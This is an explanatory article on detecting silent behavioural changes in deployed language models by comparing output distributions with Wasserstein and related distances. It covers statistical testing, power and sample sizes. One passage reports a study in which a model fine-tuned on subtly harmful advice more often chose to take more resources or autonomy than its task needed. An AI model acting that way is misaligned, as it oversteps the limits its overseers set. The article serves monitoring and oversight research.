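# Detecting behavioural change in deployed AI systems with Wasserstein distance between output distributions

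## What counts as behavioural change, and how two sets of outputs are compared

Behavioural change detection is the practice of inferring, from the outputs of a deployed AI model, whether the model still behaves as it did at some earlier time. People need it because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Suppose a company builds a customer-service tool on a language model that it rents from a provider, and tests the tool in March. In June the invoice lists the same model name, but the model may behave differently, and the company cannot inspect its internals to check.

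The usual way to check for behavioural change is to recompute one or a few summary scores from many outputs, such as accuracy, refusal rate or mean toxicity. The alternative is to compare the whole distribution of outputs before and after. One measure for this is Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Both methods use samples of text, so the checker has to separate real change from chance differences between samples.

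### What can change beneath a fixed name

A deployed system's behaviour can change when the provider changes its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The provider may fine-tune them (train the model further on new examples) or quantize them (store them at lower precision so that the model costs less to run). Other parts of the system also affect its answers. The provider usually places a system prompt, a standing instruction, before the user's text. Sampling settings such as temperature control how much chance enters the choice of each token, a word or piece of a word. The inference software and the hardware matter too, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds caching and the routing of requests between machines.

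Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. In August and September of that year, three infrastructure bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude models (InfoQ, 2025). At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went unnoticed for weeks (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

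In a case from spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before it answers. A caching bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for an hour. And a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies. The model names and the API, the interface through which programmers call the models directly, stayed the same. A customer monitoring the API would have correctly found no change, while people using the coding tool got worse results. Monitoring should therefore cover the whole system that one uses.

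A model's behaviour may change even when its provider promises fixed weights. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same moral dilemmas in June and August. Anthropic's documentation rules out changes to the weights behind a published model name but allows changes to the serving software. With reasoning switched off, the order of the options affected the answers about half as much in August as in June. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons showed similar falls. Huang could not identify the cause.

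The usual measures of a service's health are uptime, the share of time it answers, and latency, the time it takes to answer. An endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a named model to customers) can do well on both while serving a cheaper copy of the model, because neither measure depends on what the answers contain.

### Why two differing answers prove nothing

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Its output distribution is the probability that it gives each possible output to a given prompt or set of prompts. The simplest check for behavioural change, sending an old prompt again to see whether the old answer comes back, fails because the answer can differ even when this distribution has not changed.

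Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how wide that distribution can be by repeatedly sending identical prompts to two models. At a temperature of 0.7, the number of distinct answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was 99 per cent of the number of runs. At temperature 0, which should in principle remove the randomness, it was still 24 per cent. Nicholson's measure counts any change of wording as a new answer, so it overstates how much the behaviour varies, but the results still show that the simple check is unreliable. Answers vary at temperature 0 because providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different processors.

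A single pair of answers is weak evidence of behavioural change. If a model refuses a certain borderline request 90 per cent of the time, two of its answers will disagree, one refusing and one complying, in 18 per cent of pairs. If an update lowers the refusal rate to 80 per cent, which doubles the rate of compliance, an answer from before the update and one from after will disagree in 26 per cent of pairs, only 8 percentage points more than without the update.

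Some of the evidence offered for silent changes could also arise by chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for governing model updates, reports a small manual trial in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. The paper treats this as a hint of silent infrastructure changes. That may be right, but an unchanged model that passes such a test nine times in ten would also produce a pass followed by a failure in 9 per cent of cases.

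### From prompts to a decision

A monitor, the person or program doing the checking, has to collect many outputs at two different times and compare the collections. The earlier collection, called the baseline sample, is gathered at the start or from a trusted copy of the model. Most methods then follow the same steps, each of which discards some information.

A comparison begins with a choice of prompts. Leshin and colleagues use a fixed, general-purpose set and send 800 short requests each time they sample an endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues, in their 2025 method, send the single letter "x" and read the logprobs of the first token returned (a logprob is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token, and some providers return it with the text). A comparison cannot detect a change that appears only on prompts it doesn't use. The settings also affect what it can detect. Kaplan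 (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked whether it would take more resources or autonomy than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, the default setting, its answers looked the same as those of a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often.

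Next, the monitor samples outputs, often cutting off the later part of an answer to save money. It then converts each text into a form that a computer can compare, either a score, such as a toxicity rating between 0 and 1, or an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that similar texts lie close together. A toxicity rating doesn't measure whether the answer was true. An embedding keeps much more information, but two prescriptions that differ by one digit may well have nearly identical embeddings. Coarse labels lose the most information. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, proposes counting the requests on which two versions choose a different type of outcome (answer, abstain or escalate to a human), but acknowledges that this count misses changes in an answer's content when the type stays the same.

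Unlike a distribution measure, an average score discards the spread and shape of the scores, and averaging over different kinds of question can hide a large change in one kind when most of the others stay the same. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of behaviour, Kaplan found that the overall score did not move, although two of the dimensions had clearly shifted. Huang found something similar within one model. The order effect halved, but a second measure, of how much the answer depended on whether the model was asked if it approved or if it opposed, stayed at exactly −0.273. Leshin and colleagues guard against this by computing a distance for each prompt and summing the distances, so that opposite changes on two prompts add up instead of cancelling.

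The comparison usually produces a single number. Deciding whether behaviour has changed requires knowing how large that number would be if nothing had changed.

### Two-sample tests, false alarms and power

A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed several kinds of API audit as two-sample tests, and much of the later work follows it. The most common version is the permutation test, which needs almost no assumptions about the distribution's shape. If the model has not changed, the date on each answer is an arbitrary label, so shuffling the dates should not systematically change the measured difference between the two sets.

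In a toy example, a monitor sends the same question four times in March and four times in June, and counts the words in each answer.

| | Words per answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| March | 40, 42, 45, 47 | 43.5 |
| June | 44, 52, 55, 58 | 52.25 |

The June answers are 8.75 words longer on average. To judge that gap, the monitor pools the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, 6 produce a gap of at least 8.75 words in either direction. The p-value is the share of splits that do so, 6/70, or about 0.086. By convention, a monitor raises an alarm only when the p-value is below 0.05, so it raises none here. If the shortest June answer had been 48 words long, every June answer would have been longer than every March answer. Only 2 of the 70 splits would then have produced a gap as large as the real one, and the p-value would have been about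 0.029.

Realistic samples can be split in far too many ways to list, so a program draws a few thousand splits at random. The same test can use a Wasserstein distance, or the summed distance of Leshin and colleagues, instead of the difference between means. With several prompts, the program must shuffle outputs only within each prompt, or differences between the prompts will hide any difference between the dates.

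The threshold of 0.05 sets the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor who tests every hour at that level should expect more than one false alarm a day. Testing many features at once also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent features, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), which compares the distributions of linguistic features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, uses the Bonferroni correction. This divides the threshold by the number of tests, but makes each test less sensitive. For repeated checks over time, *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that one may check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate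 above its limit. It starts at 1, and each new batch of answers multiplies it by a factor. If nothing has changed, that factor averages at most 1, and the chance that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the monitor checks it.

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when there is one. If each sample in the toy case had only three answers, there would be just 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three, and even a perfect separation would give a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. The test's power at the 5 per cent level would therefore be zero, however much the model had changed.

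Monitoring reports rarely state the statistical power of their tests, and Kaplan's main complaint about the field is that a report of "no change" means very little without it. Kaplan's remedy starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Across 40 model configurations, 2 of these comparisons showed a spurious difference on the questions about self-interest, which is what a 5 per cent false-alarm rate predicts. At that rate, the smallest change that a test will catch 80 per cent of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference. Catching a fall in refusals from 90 to 80 per cent therefore takes roughly 200 independent answers in each sample, and catching a change half as large takes about four times as many. Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect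 only shifts of 11 to 23 percentage points.

The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless the test's power is known. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models, applies a two-sample test to their outputs and warns that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the model faithfully, because the result applies only to the samples tested. All of these calculations also assume stationarity, meaning that the output distribution stays the same over time as long as nobody changes the system.

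### Has anything changed, has this behaviour changed, and is it worse?

People who monitor models want different things from the comparison, and a method that serves one of them can be useless to another.

A researcher reproducing an experiment needs to know whether anything has changed. In this strict sense, two systems are the same only if they have the same output distribution for every prompt, the definition Chauvin and colleagues adopt in their 2025 paper. No monitor can try every prompt, so in practice it looks for any difference on a few prompts that are sensitive to change. Such a test should flag a new graphics card as readily as a new model, if the card alters the outputs.

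Other people care about a specific behaviour. Richter and colleagues describe a company that keeps fine-tuning its model for certain tasks and wants to be alerted only to drastic side effects elsewhere. A test for strict equality is useless to that company because it changed the model on purpose. The researchers therefore score each output for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and test whether the distance between the old and new distributions of scores exceeds a tolerance, ε. Setting ε to zero forbids any change in the scores, which might suit a regulator checking a certified model, but the test still covers only the behaviour that the score measures.

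A distance has no sign, so it cannot show whether the model has become better or worse. A model whose toxicity scores all fall by 0.1 is as far from its baseline as one whose scores all rise by 0.1. *RADE* makes the same point about its count of changed outcomes, where a nonzero value may reflect an improvement and is used to pick out requests that somebody should inspect. A summary score with a good end and a bad end, such as accuracy, does give a direction, but it still depends on a judgement about what to count. When Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort in its coding tool, its internal tests showed slightly less capable answers and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a fair trade. Its users disagreed, and the company changed the setting back a month later.

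## What Wasserstein distance registers and an average misses

Wasserstein distance does not show whether scores rose or fell, but it can be large even when the average has not changed. Suppose a monitor scores 100 answers for toxicity in March, and all of them score 0.10. In June, 90 answers score 0.05 and 10 score 0.55. The mean is 0.10 in both months, but one in ten June answers is far more toxic than any answer in March. Between the two sets of scores, W1 is 0.09 and W2 is 0.15.

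### The cheapest way to move probability

The idea behind these numbers comes from the mathematician Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 asked how to turn one pile of sand into another with the least effort. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) defines the modern version with a transport plan, a table that lists how much probability goes from each old output to each new one. Each row must add up to the old output's probability, and each column to the new output's probability. The ground cost measures how far apart two outputs are. For scores, it is the difference between them.

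The cost of a plan is the sum, over all its moves, of the probability moved times the distance. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1 = minimum over all plans of Σ (probability moved × distance)

W2 squares each distance before adding and takes the square root at the end:

W2 = √(minimum over all plans of Σ (probability moved × distance²))

In the toxicity example there is only one possible plan, because all the March scores are the same. Nine tenths of the probability moves down by 0.05 and one tenth moves up by 0.45.

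W1 = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09

W2 = √(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45²) = √0.0225 = 0.15

The mean does not change because the fall and the rise cancel (−0.045 + 0.045 = 0), whereas W1 adds their sizes (0.045 + 0.045 = 0.09). W2 gives extra weight to long moves, so the ten answers that jumped account for half of W1 but 90 per cent of the squared W2. For the same reason, one badly scored answer distorts W2 more than W1. Peyré and Cuturi note that a transport cost proportional to distance is usually more robust to outliers and noise than a squared one.

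If the ground cost is a proper distance, so are W1 and W2. They are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so any change in the distribution of scores makes them positive, although chance alone also makes them positive between two finite samples. They also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from March to June is at most the sum of the distances from March to April, April to May and May to June. Because it can equal that sum, a monitor that compares each month only with the month before may miss a long drift made of small steps. This is a reason to keep the original baseline sample.

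### Sorting the scores, or measuring an area

For single numbers, sorting gives the optimal transport plan without a search. With two samples of equal size, one sorts both and pairs the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. W1 is the average gap within the pairs. *Statistical optimal transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) explains that the same pairing is also optimal for W2.

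In the earlier word-count example, the gaps within pairs are 4, 10, 10 and 11 words, so W1 is their average, 8.75 words. The two means also differ by 8.75 words. W1 equals the difference between the means whenever all the pairs move in the same direction, because no changes cancel out in the mean.

An equivalent formula works for samples of any size. Each month has a cumulative curve, which shows for every score t the share of answers that score t or less, and W1 is the area between the two curves. The gap between the curves at t is the share of probability that must move past t to turn the old distribution into the new one. Moving that share across a short stretch of the scale contributes the share times the stretch's length to W1, and adding up all the stretches gives the area.

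In the toxicity example, the gap is 0.9 between the scores 0.05 and 0.10, because 90 per cent of the June answers score 0.05 or less and every March answer scores at least 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.55 the gap is 0.1. The area is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.09, as before. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025), which describes a widely used Python library's code for this calculation, argues for the equality by contradiction. It takes the plan that moves probability in order along the scale, supposes that another plan requires less total movement, and shows that this other plan could always be improved.

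Embeddings have no such order, because each one is a long list of numbers. With only 70 outputs in each sample, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to pair them off. Linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity under constraints, finds the best one without trying them all, but it takes much more computation than sorting.

### The largest gap that any gradual score could show

W1 has a second definition that ties it directly to averages. Take any rule f that gives each output a number, with the restriction that the numbers for two outputs never differ by more than the ground cost between them. Mathematicians call such a rule 1-Lipschitz. W1 is the largest difference between the old and new averages that any rule of this kind can produce:

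W1 = maximum over all 1-Lipschitz f of (average of f in June − average of f in March)

One half of this result is easy to derive. Under any transport plan, the change in the average of f is the sum, over all the moves, of the probability moved times the change in f along that move. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, its change along a move cannot exceed the ground cost of the move, so the change in the average cannot exceed the cost of the plan. This holds for the optimal plan, whose cost is W1. Peyré and Cuturi obtain the other half, that the change in the average equals W1 for some rule, from the duality theory of linear programming.

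A score on the toxicity scale is itself a 1-Lipschitz rule, with f(x) = x. So the difference between two means never exceeds W1. W1 in turn never exceeds W2, because the average of a set of distances is at most the square root of their average square. Together:

difference in means ≤ W1 ≤ W2

In the example, the three numbers are 0, 0.09 and 0.15. The rule whose average changes by W1 is f(x) = |x − 0.10|, the distance of a score from 0.10. Its average rose from 0 in March to 0.09 in June, so monitoring that average would have caught the change. W1 is the largest change in average over all the candidate rules, so it can be used without choosing the right rule in advance.

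The bound does not cover scores that jump, and many useful summary scores do. For example, the number of answers above 0.5 rises from 0 in March to 10 in June. This count detects the change as reliably as W1 does, shows that the change is for the worse, and is easy to understand. It can also change far more than W1 does. If every answer moved from 0.499 to 0.501, the share above 0.5 would rise from zero to 100 per cent, while W1 would be only 0.002.

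The weakness of a count is that somebody has to choose the threshold beforehand. Had the June scores been 0.06 for 90 answers and 0.46 for the other 10, the mean would still be 0.10 and the count above 0.5 would still be zero, but W1 would be 0.072. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught that change, and so would the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean. A fair test would therefore compare Wasserstein distance not just with a mean but with a mean, a standard deviation and two or three thresholds together, since a monitor could track all of these with almost no extra effort.

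*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave language models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the effects found in people, including their direction and statistical significance. But the distribution of the models' answers, compared using Wasserstein distance, often differed from the human distribution, and much of the difference was in how widely the answers spread. In one of the experiments, people order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. A model that made the same mistake by the same amount every time would reproduce this effect with none of the variation in human answers. The study compares models with people, so it does not measure how often a silent update changes the distribution of a model's answers without changing their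 average.

### Splitting the distance into mean, spread and shape

A bare distance of 0.15 does not tell a monitor what to look for. For single-number scores, however, one can split the squared W2 into three parts:

W2² = (m − m′)² + (s − s′)² + 2ss′(1 − ρ)

Here m and m′ are the two means, s and s′ are the two standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the sorted scores of the two distributions. The first term measures a change in the mean, the second a change in spread, and the third a change in shape.

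Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, credit the formula to Irpino and Romano and give a short proof. W2² is the average squared gap between paired scores. Each score is the mean of its distribution plus a deviation. The deviations average to zero, so the terms that multiply a deviation by a mean vanish, which leaves (m − m′)² plus the average squared gap between the deviations. The second term expands to s² + s′² − 2ss′ρ, which equals (s − s′)² + 2ss′(1 − ρ).

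The correlation ρ measures how close the points in a QQ plot are to a straight line, where the plot shows the sorted scores from one month against the sorted scores from the other. Irpino and Verde (2011), in *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables*, use this plot to interpret the shape term. If the points lie on a straight line, ρ is 1 and the shape term is zero, because shifting and stretching one distribution is enough to produce the other.

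In the toxicity example, W2² comes entirely from the change in spread. The means are equal, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.15, and the shape term is zero because the March scores have no spread. A monitor that tracked only the standard deviation would therefore have measured the same change of 0.15.

The distribution of scores can change while the mean and standard deviation stay the same. Suppose half the March answers score 0.40 and half score 0.60, while in June 80 per cent score 0.45 and 20 per cent score 0.70. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.10 in both months. But ρ is only 0.5, so the shape term is 2 × 0.10 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01, and W2 is its square root, 0.10. Counts above a threshold also detect this change, but whether they rise or fall depends on the threshold. The share above 0.50 falls from 50 to 20 per cent, while the share above 0.65 rises from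 zero to 20 per cent.

Biologists already use this split to diagnose how gene activity differs between two conditions. The W2-based two-sample test in *Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR* (Schefzik, Flesch and Goncalves, 2021) reports how much of the difference comes from the mean, the variance and the shape. The same breakdown would suit toxicity scores or answer lengths.

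W1 has its own split, which can give a different result for the same data. *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (2026) sets out a version by Resin and colleagues that compares how the two ends of every central range of scores move, such as the middle 50 per cent or the middle 80 per cent. If both ends move the same way, the common movement counts as a shift; if the range widens or narrows, that counts as a change in dispersion. In the toxicity example, this method attributes 0.04 of the 0.09 to a downward shift and 0.05 to wider dispersion. It finds a shift even though the mean did not move, which is consistent because most of the answers became slightly less toxic. A monitor who reports "no shift" or "a shift" should therefore say which split they used.

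With embeddings, the squared distance between the means still separates from the rest, but the rest no longer divides so neatly. Peyré and Cuturi give a formula for W2 between Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions that needs only the means and the covariances, which describe how the numbers in the embeddings spread and vary together. For other distributions, the same formula gives a lower bound on W2. This bound is quick to compute, but it misses any change that leaves the means and covariances the same.

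### Other distances on the same example

Several other measures also compare whole distributions. They differ mainly in how much they depend on how far scores move. The table gives their values for two changes from a baseline where every answer scores 0.10. One is the change described above, and the other is a trivial rise of 0.001 in every score. The rows use different scales, so the values are best compared within each row.

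| Measure | 90 answers fall to 0.05, 10 jump to 0.55 | All 100 answers rise to 0.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0.001 |
| W1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| W2 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.9 | 1 |
| Energy distance | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| MMD, Gaussian, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Total variation distance is half the sum, over all possible outputs, of the absolute change in their probability. Equivalently, it is the largest change in the probability of any event. It ignores how far apart two outputs are, so both changes in the table reach its maximum of 1. Grouping the scores into bins of width 0.2 would reduce the values to 0.1 and 0, but the answer then depends on where the bins begin and end. One can also think of total variation as W1 with a ground cost of 0 between identical outputs and 1 between any others. (Peyré and Cuturi state this relation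 without the factor of one half, which doubles the figure.)

Because total variation ignores how far apart outputs are, it gives a strong guarantee when applied to the outputs themselves. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bound on total variation also bounds the change in any fixed evaluation metric. If two versions of a model are 0.02 apart in total variation, no refusal rate, pass rate or other yes-or-no measure can differ between them by more than 2 percentage points, including measures nobody has thought of yet. Total variation is the natural choice for someone who wants to know whether anything has changed, or whose outputs are unordered categories.

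However, total variation is hard to estimate from complete texts. Nearly every answer to an open question is unique, so two samples from an unchanged model may share almost no texts and appear to be the maximum distance apart. Price and colleagues instead work with the model's choice of each next token. They prefer total variation to Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, because Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if one version can produce an output that the other never does, as when one version picks each token from the 20 most likely candidates and the other from the 30 most likely.

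When answers do have an order, ignoring it throws away information. On a survey scale that runs from "strongly agree" through "agree" and "disagree" to "strongly disagree", total variation treats a move of one step the same as a move of three, while W1 assigns them distances of 1 and 3. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses W1 for this reason, and divides it by the largest possible distance on the scale, here 3, so that questions with different numbers of options can be compared. This choice of ground cost assumes that all the steps are equally large, though the differences in opinion they represent may not be.

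The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) places it in the same family as W1, which is the total area of the gap, and the Cramér distance, which uses the area of the squared gap. In the toxicity example the largest gap is 0.9, and it comes entirely from the 90 answers that fell by a harmless 0.05. It would still be 0.9 if the other ten had jumped to 0.95 instead of 0.55. The trivial rise of 0.001 even gives a higher value than the serious change.

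The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is still useful when the units of a score mean little. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't affect it. Suppose a second language model rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. Nobody can say whether the step from 0.2 to 0.3 is as large as the step from 0.7 to 0.8, but W1 treats them as equal. Kolmogorov–Smirnov avoids that assumption, but it does not extend easily to embeddings, which have no single order.

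Energy distance uses average distances between pairs of outputs. Its square is twice the average distance between a March answer and a June answer, minus the average distance between two March answers, minus the average distance between two June answers. In the example, the energy distance is √(2 × 0.09 − 0 − 0.09) = 0.30. For single-number scores, the squared energy distance is also twice the area under the squared gap between the cumulative curves. Squaring shrinks small gaps relative to large ones, so here 90 per cent of the squared distance comes from the many answers that moved slightly and only 10 per cent from the few that jumped. For W2, these proportions are reversed.

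Energy distance is attractive for embeddings because it needs only pairwise distances, with no search for an optimal transport plan and no setting to tune. Its values are harder to interpret than those of W1. If all the differences between scores double, W1 doubles too, but energy distance grows only by a factor of about 1.4. Monitors should also avoid squaring the pairwise distances. Peyré and Cuturi show that this reduces energy distance to the distance between the means, so a monitor would again be comparing only averages.

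Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distances with similarities. Its square is the average similarity within the March answers, plus the average similarity within the June answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. The user chooses the similarity measure, often the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A number called the bandwidth sets how quickly it falls.

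The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.1, MMD in the toxicity example is 0.48. With a bandwidth of 1, it is only 0.019, whereas a rise of 0.15 in every answer, which has the same W2, would give an MMD of 0.15. A wide bandwidth therefore makes MMD do little more than compare means. If the bandwidth is too narrow, all outputs beyond a short distance count as equally dissimilar. Peyré and Cuturi advise matching the bandwidth to the typical distance between observations, and warn that no single value works well when some regions are crowded and others sparse. MMD is the best choice when one can define a similarity that captures the differences that matter, which may be easier for text or computer code than defining a distance.

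W1 is preferable when it matters how far scores move and the score has meaningful units. A company can compare a result of "0.09 on the toxicity scale" with a tolerance set beforehand. W2 suits a monitor who worries more about a few large moves than about many small ones, or who wants to split the change into mean, spread and shape. These considerations don't determine which measure detects the most changes from a limited number of answers.

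### Changes that a distance does not recover

If each answer either passes or fails, every score is 0 or 1, and probability can move only between those two values. When accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent, the optimal plan moves 0.05 of the probability over a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.05, the difference between the pass rates. W2 is the square root of this, about 0.22, which is larger but contains the same information. Every other distance in the table also depends only on the difference between the two rates. The split of W2 can mislead here, because it would attribute 93 per cent of the squared distance to shape, although only the pass rate can change.

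A monitor who has only an accuracy figure therefore gains nothing from Wasserstein distance. Such a monitor would need richer data, such as partial marks, answer lengths, the answers themselves or the results for each question.

Computing the distance separately for each prompt matters as much as the choice of distance. Suppose a model passes prompt A 90 per cent of the time and prompt B 10 per cent of the time, and an update swaps the two rates. If the monitor pools the answers, half of them pass both before and after the update, so every distance between the pools is zero. W1 is 0.8 for each prompt when computed separately. Pooling can never make W1 larger than the average of the separate values, because the transport plans for the separate prompts can always be combined into a plan for the pool, and the pool may allow another plan that moves probability a shorter average distance. Here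 that other plan cancels the losses on A against the gains on B, but a customer who only asks A doesn't benefit from the gains on B.

The summed distance of Leshin and colleagues would detect the swap, but so would a table of pass rates by prompt, because both treat each prompt separately. Separating the prompts leaves fewer answers for each comparison, so chance affects the results more.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem. If one answer in 10,000 moves from a toxicity of 0 to a toxicity of 1, W1 rises by at most 0.0001. It would rise as much if every answer became 0.0001 more toxic, which nobody would notice. W2 does better, reaching 0.01 if nothing else has changed, but ordinary variation between samples would easily hide that too. Yet a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 100 of the extreme ones daily. Both distances weight a change by how much probability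 moves, while the harm may depend on the single worst answer. Counting a specific rare failure directly, on prompts likely to provoke it, is a better way to detect it.

Finally, no distance can detect a change that the score or embedding does not capture. If a model starts to recommend ten times the right dose of a medicine, in equally polite language, a toxicity scorer might rate all the answers 0.10 before and after. Every distance between the two sets of scores would then be zero, and more samples would not help.

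The same reasoning applies when a score or an embedding discards only part of the difference. If it never places two outputs further apart than the original ground distance did, W1 cannot increase, because every plan for moving the original outputs also moves their scores, over an average distance that is no greater. In the wrong-dose example, the monitor needs a score that checks the dose, and a simple average of that score would probably be enough.

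## How many outputs a Wasserstein comparison needs

Even when a score or an embedding captures a change, the monitor has only samples to compare. Two samples from an unchanged model almost always differ, so the Wasserstein distance between them is almost always above zero. Their means also differ by chance, but that difference is negative as often as positive and averages out over many comparisons. Wasserstein distance can't be negative, so its chance values don't cancel, and their average is called the noise floor.

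### The noise floor for a single score

Suppose an unchanged model's scores spread evenly over the range 0 to 1, and a monitor takes two samples of n outputs each. W1 is the area between the two cumulative curves. With n = 100, about 50 outputs in each sample should score 0.5 or less, but one sample may have 46 and the other 53, which leaves a gap of 0.07 between the curves at that point. At any score t, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2t(1 − t)/n), and its average size is about 0.8 times that. Adding up the gaps along the whole scale gives

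average W1 when nothing has changed ≈ 0.44/√n

The limit theorem behind this calculation appears in Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*. The noise floor is about 0.044 for two samples of 100 and 0.0044 for two samples of 10,000. It also shrinks with the spread of the scores, so if they fill only a tenth of the scale, the floor is a tenth as high.

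A monitor who treated a W1 of 0.044 between two samples of 100 as a real shift would therefore be wrong. But the floor reduces power only slightly in this case. A permutation test based on W1 and a test based on the difference in means would both raise an alarm above roughly 0.08. An update that raises every score by the same amount raises both measures by about that amount, so the two tests need similar numbers of outputs to detect it.

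### Why the error shrinks slowly in many dimensions

Embeddings are harder to compare because they have many dimensions. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from. For W1, if extreme values are rare enough, this distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) in one dimension, n^(−1/2) times a logarithmic factor in two, and n^(−1/d) in d dimensions for any d above two. For distributions that spread smoothly over all d dimensions, no rate faster than n^(−1/d) is possible. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace this result to Richard Dudley's work in the 1960s.

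The rates reflect two sources of error, one of which is imbalance between regions. A region that should hold half of the outputs may hold 53 per cent of a sample, and correcting this means moving a small share of the probability a long way. That share shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions.

The other source is gaps between the outputs. Fournier and Guillin divide the space into about as many cubes as the sample has outputs, so each cube is about n^(−1/d) times as wide as the space. Some outputs land in the same cube, which leaves other cubes empty. With exactly as many cubes as outputs, about 37 per cent stay empty however large the sample is. The probability that belongs in an empty cube has to be moved there from outside, typically from about one cube's width away.

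With 1,000 outputs in one dimension, the cubes are intervals of length 0.001, so the gaps hardly matter compared with the imbalance. In 24 dimensions, 1,000 cubes have sides 0.75 times the width of the space, and a million outputs would only reduce that to 0.56.

| Dimensions | Error shrinks like | Outputs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
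| 10 | n^(−1/10) | about 1,000 times as many |
| 24 | n^(−1/24) | about 17 million times as many |
| 29 | n^(−1/29) | about 540 million times as many |

Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the outputs vary, rather than on the length of the embedding. If a thousand-number embedding moved only along a curve, it would behave like a single score.

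They also prove that the error can shrink much faster in small samples than in large ones. Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three nearly fixed ways. At first, most of the error comes from misestimating their proportions, and it shrinks like n^(−1/2). It shrinks at the slower rate only once it is smaller than the differences among answers of the same kind. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) finds the same pattern under weaker assumptions, and notes that such bounds carry over to estimates of the distance between two distributions.

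### The intrinsic dimension of text embeddings

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of language-model outputs at about 24 on Chatbot Arena and 29 on RewardBench 2, two public collections of rated answers. They measured it because it affects how well their method, *OTROPE*, works. *OTROPE* evaluates a new model with human ratings of an older model's answers, using optimal transport to give more weight to the older answers that lie close to the new model's.

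To estimate how many dimensions the outputs fill, the researchers drew a ball around each of the new model's outputs and measured the share of the older model's outputs inside it. If the outputs fill d dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies that share by 2^d. The researchers averaged the shares over all the balls and plotted the average against the radius on logarithmic scales. The points lay almost perfectly on a line, whose slope estimates d.

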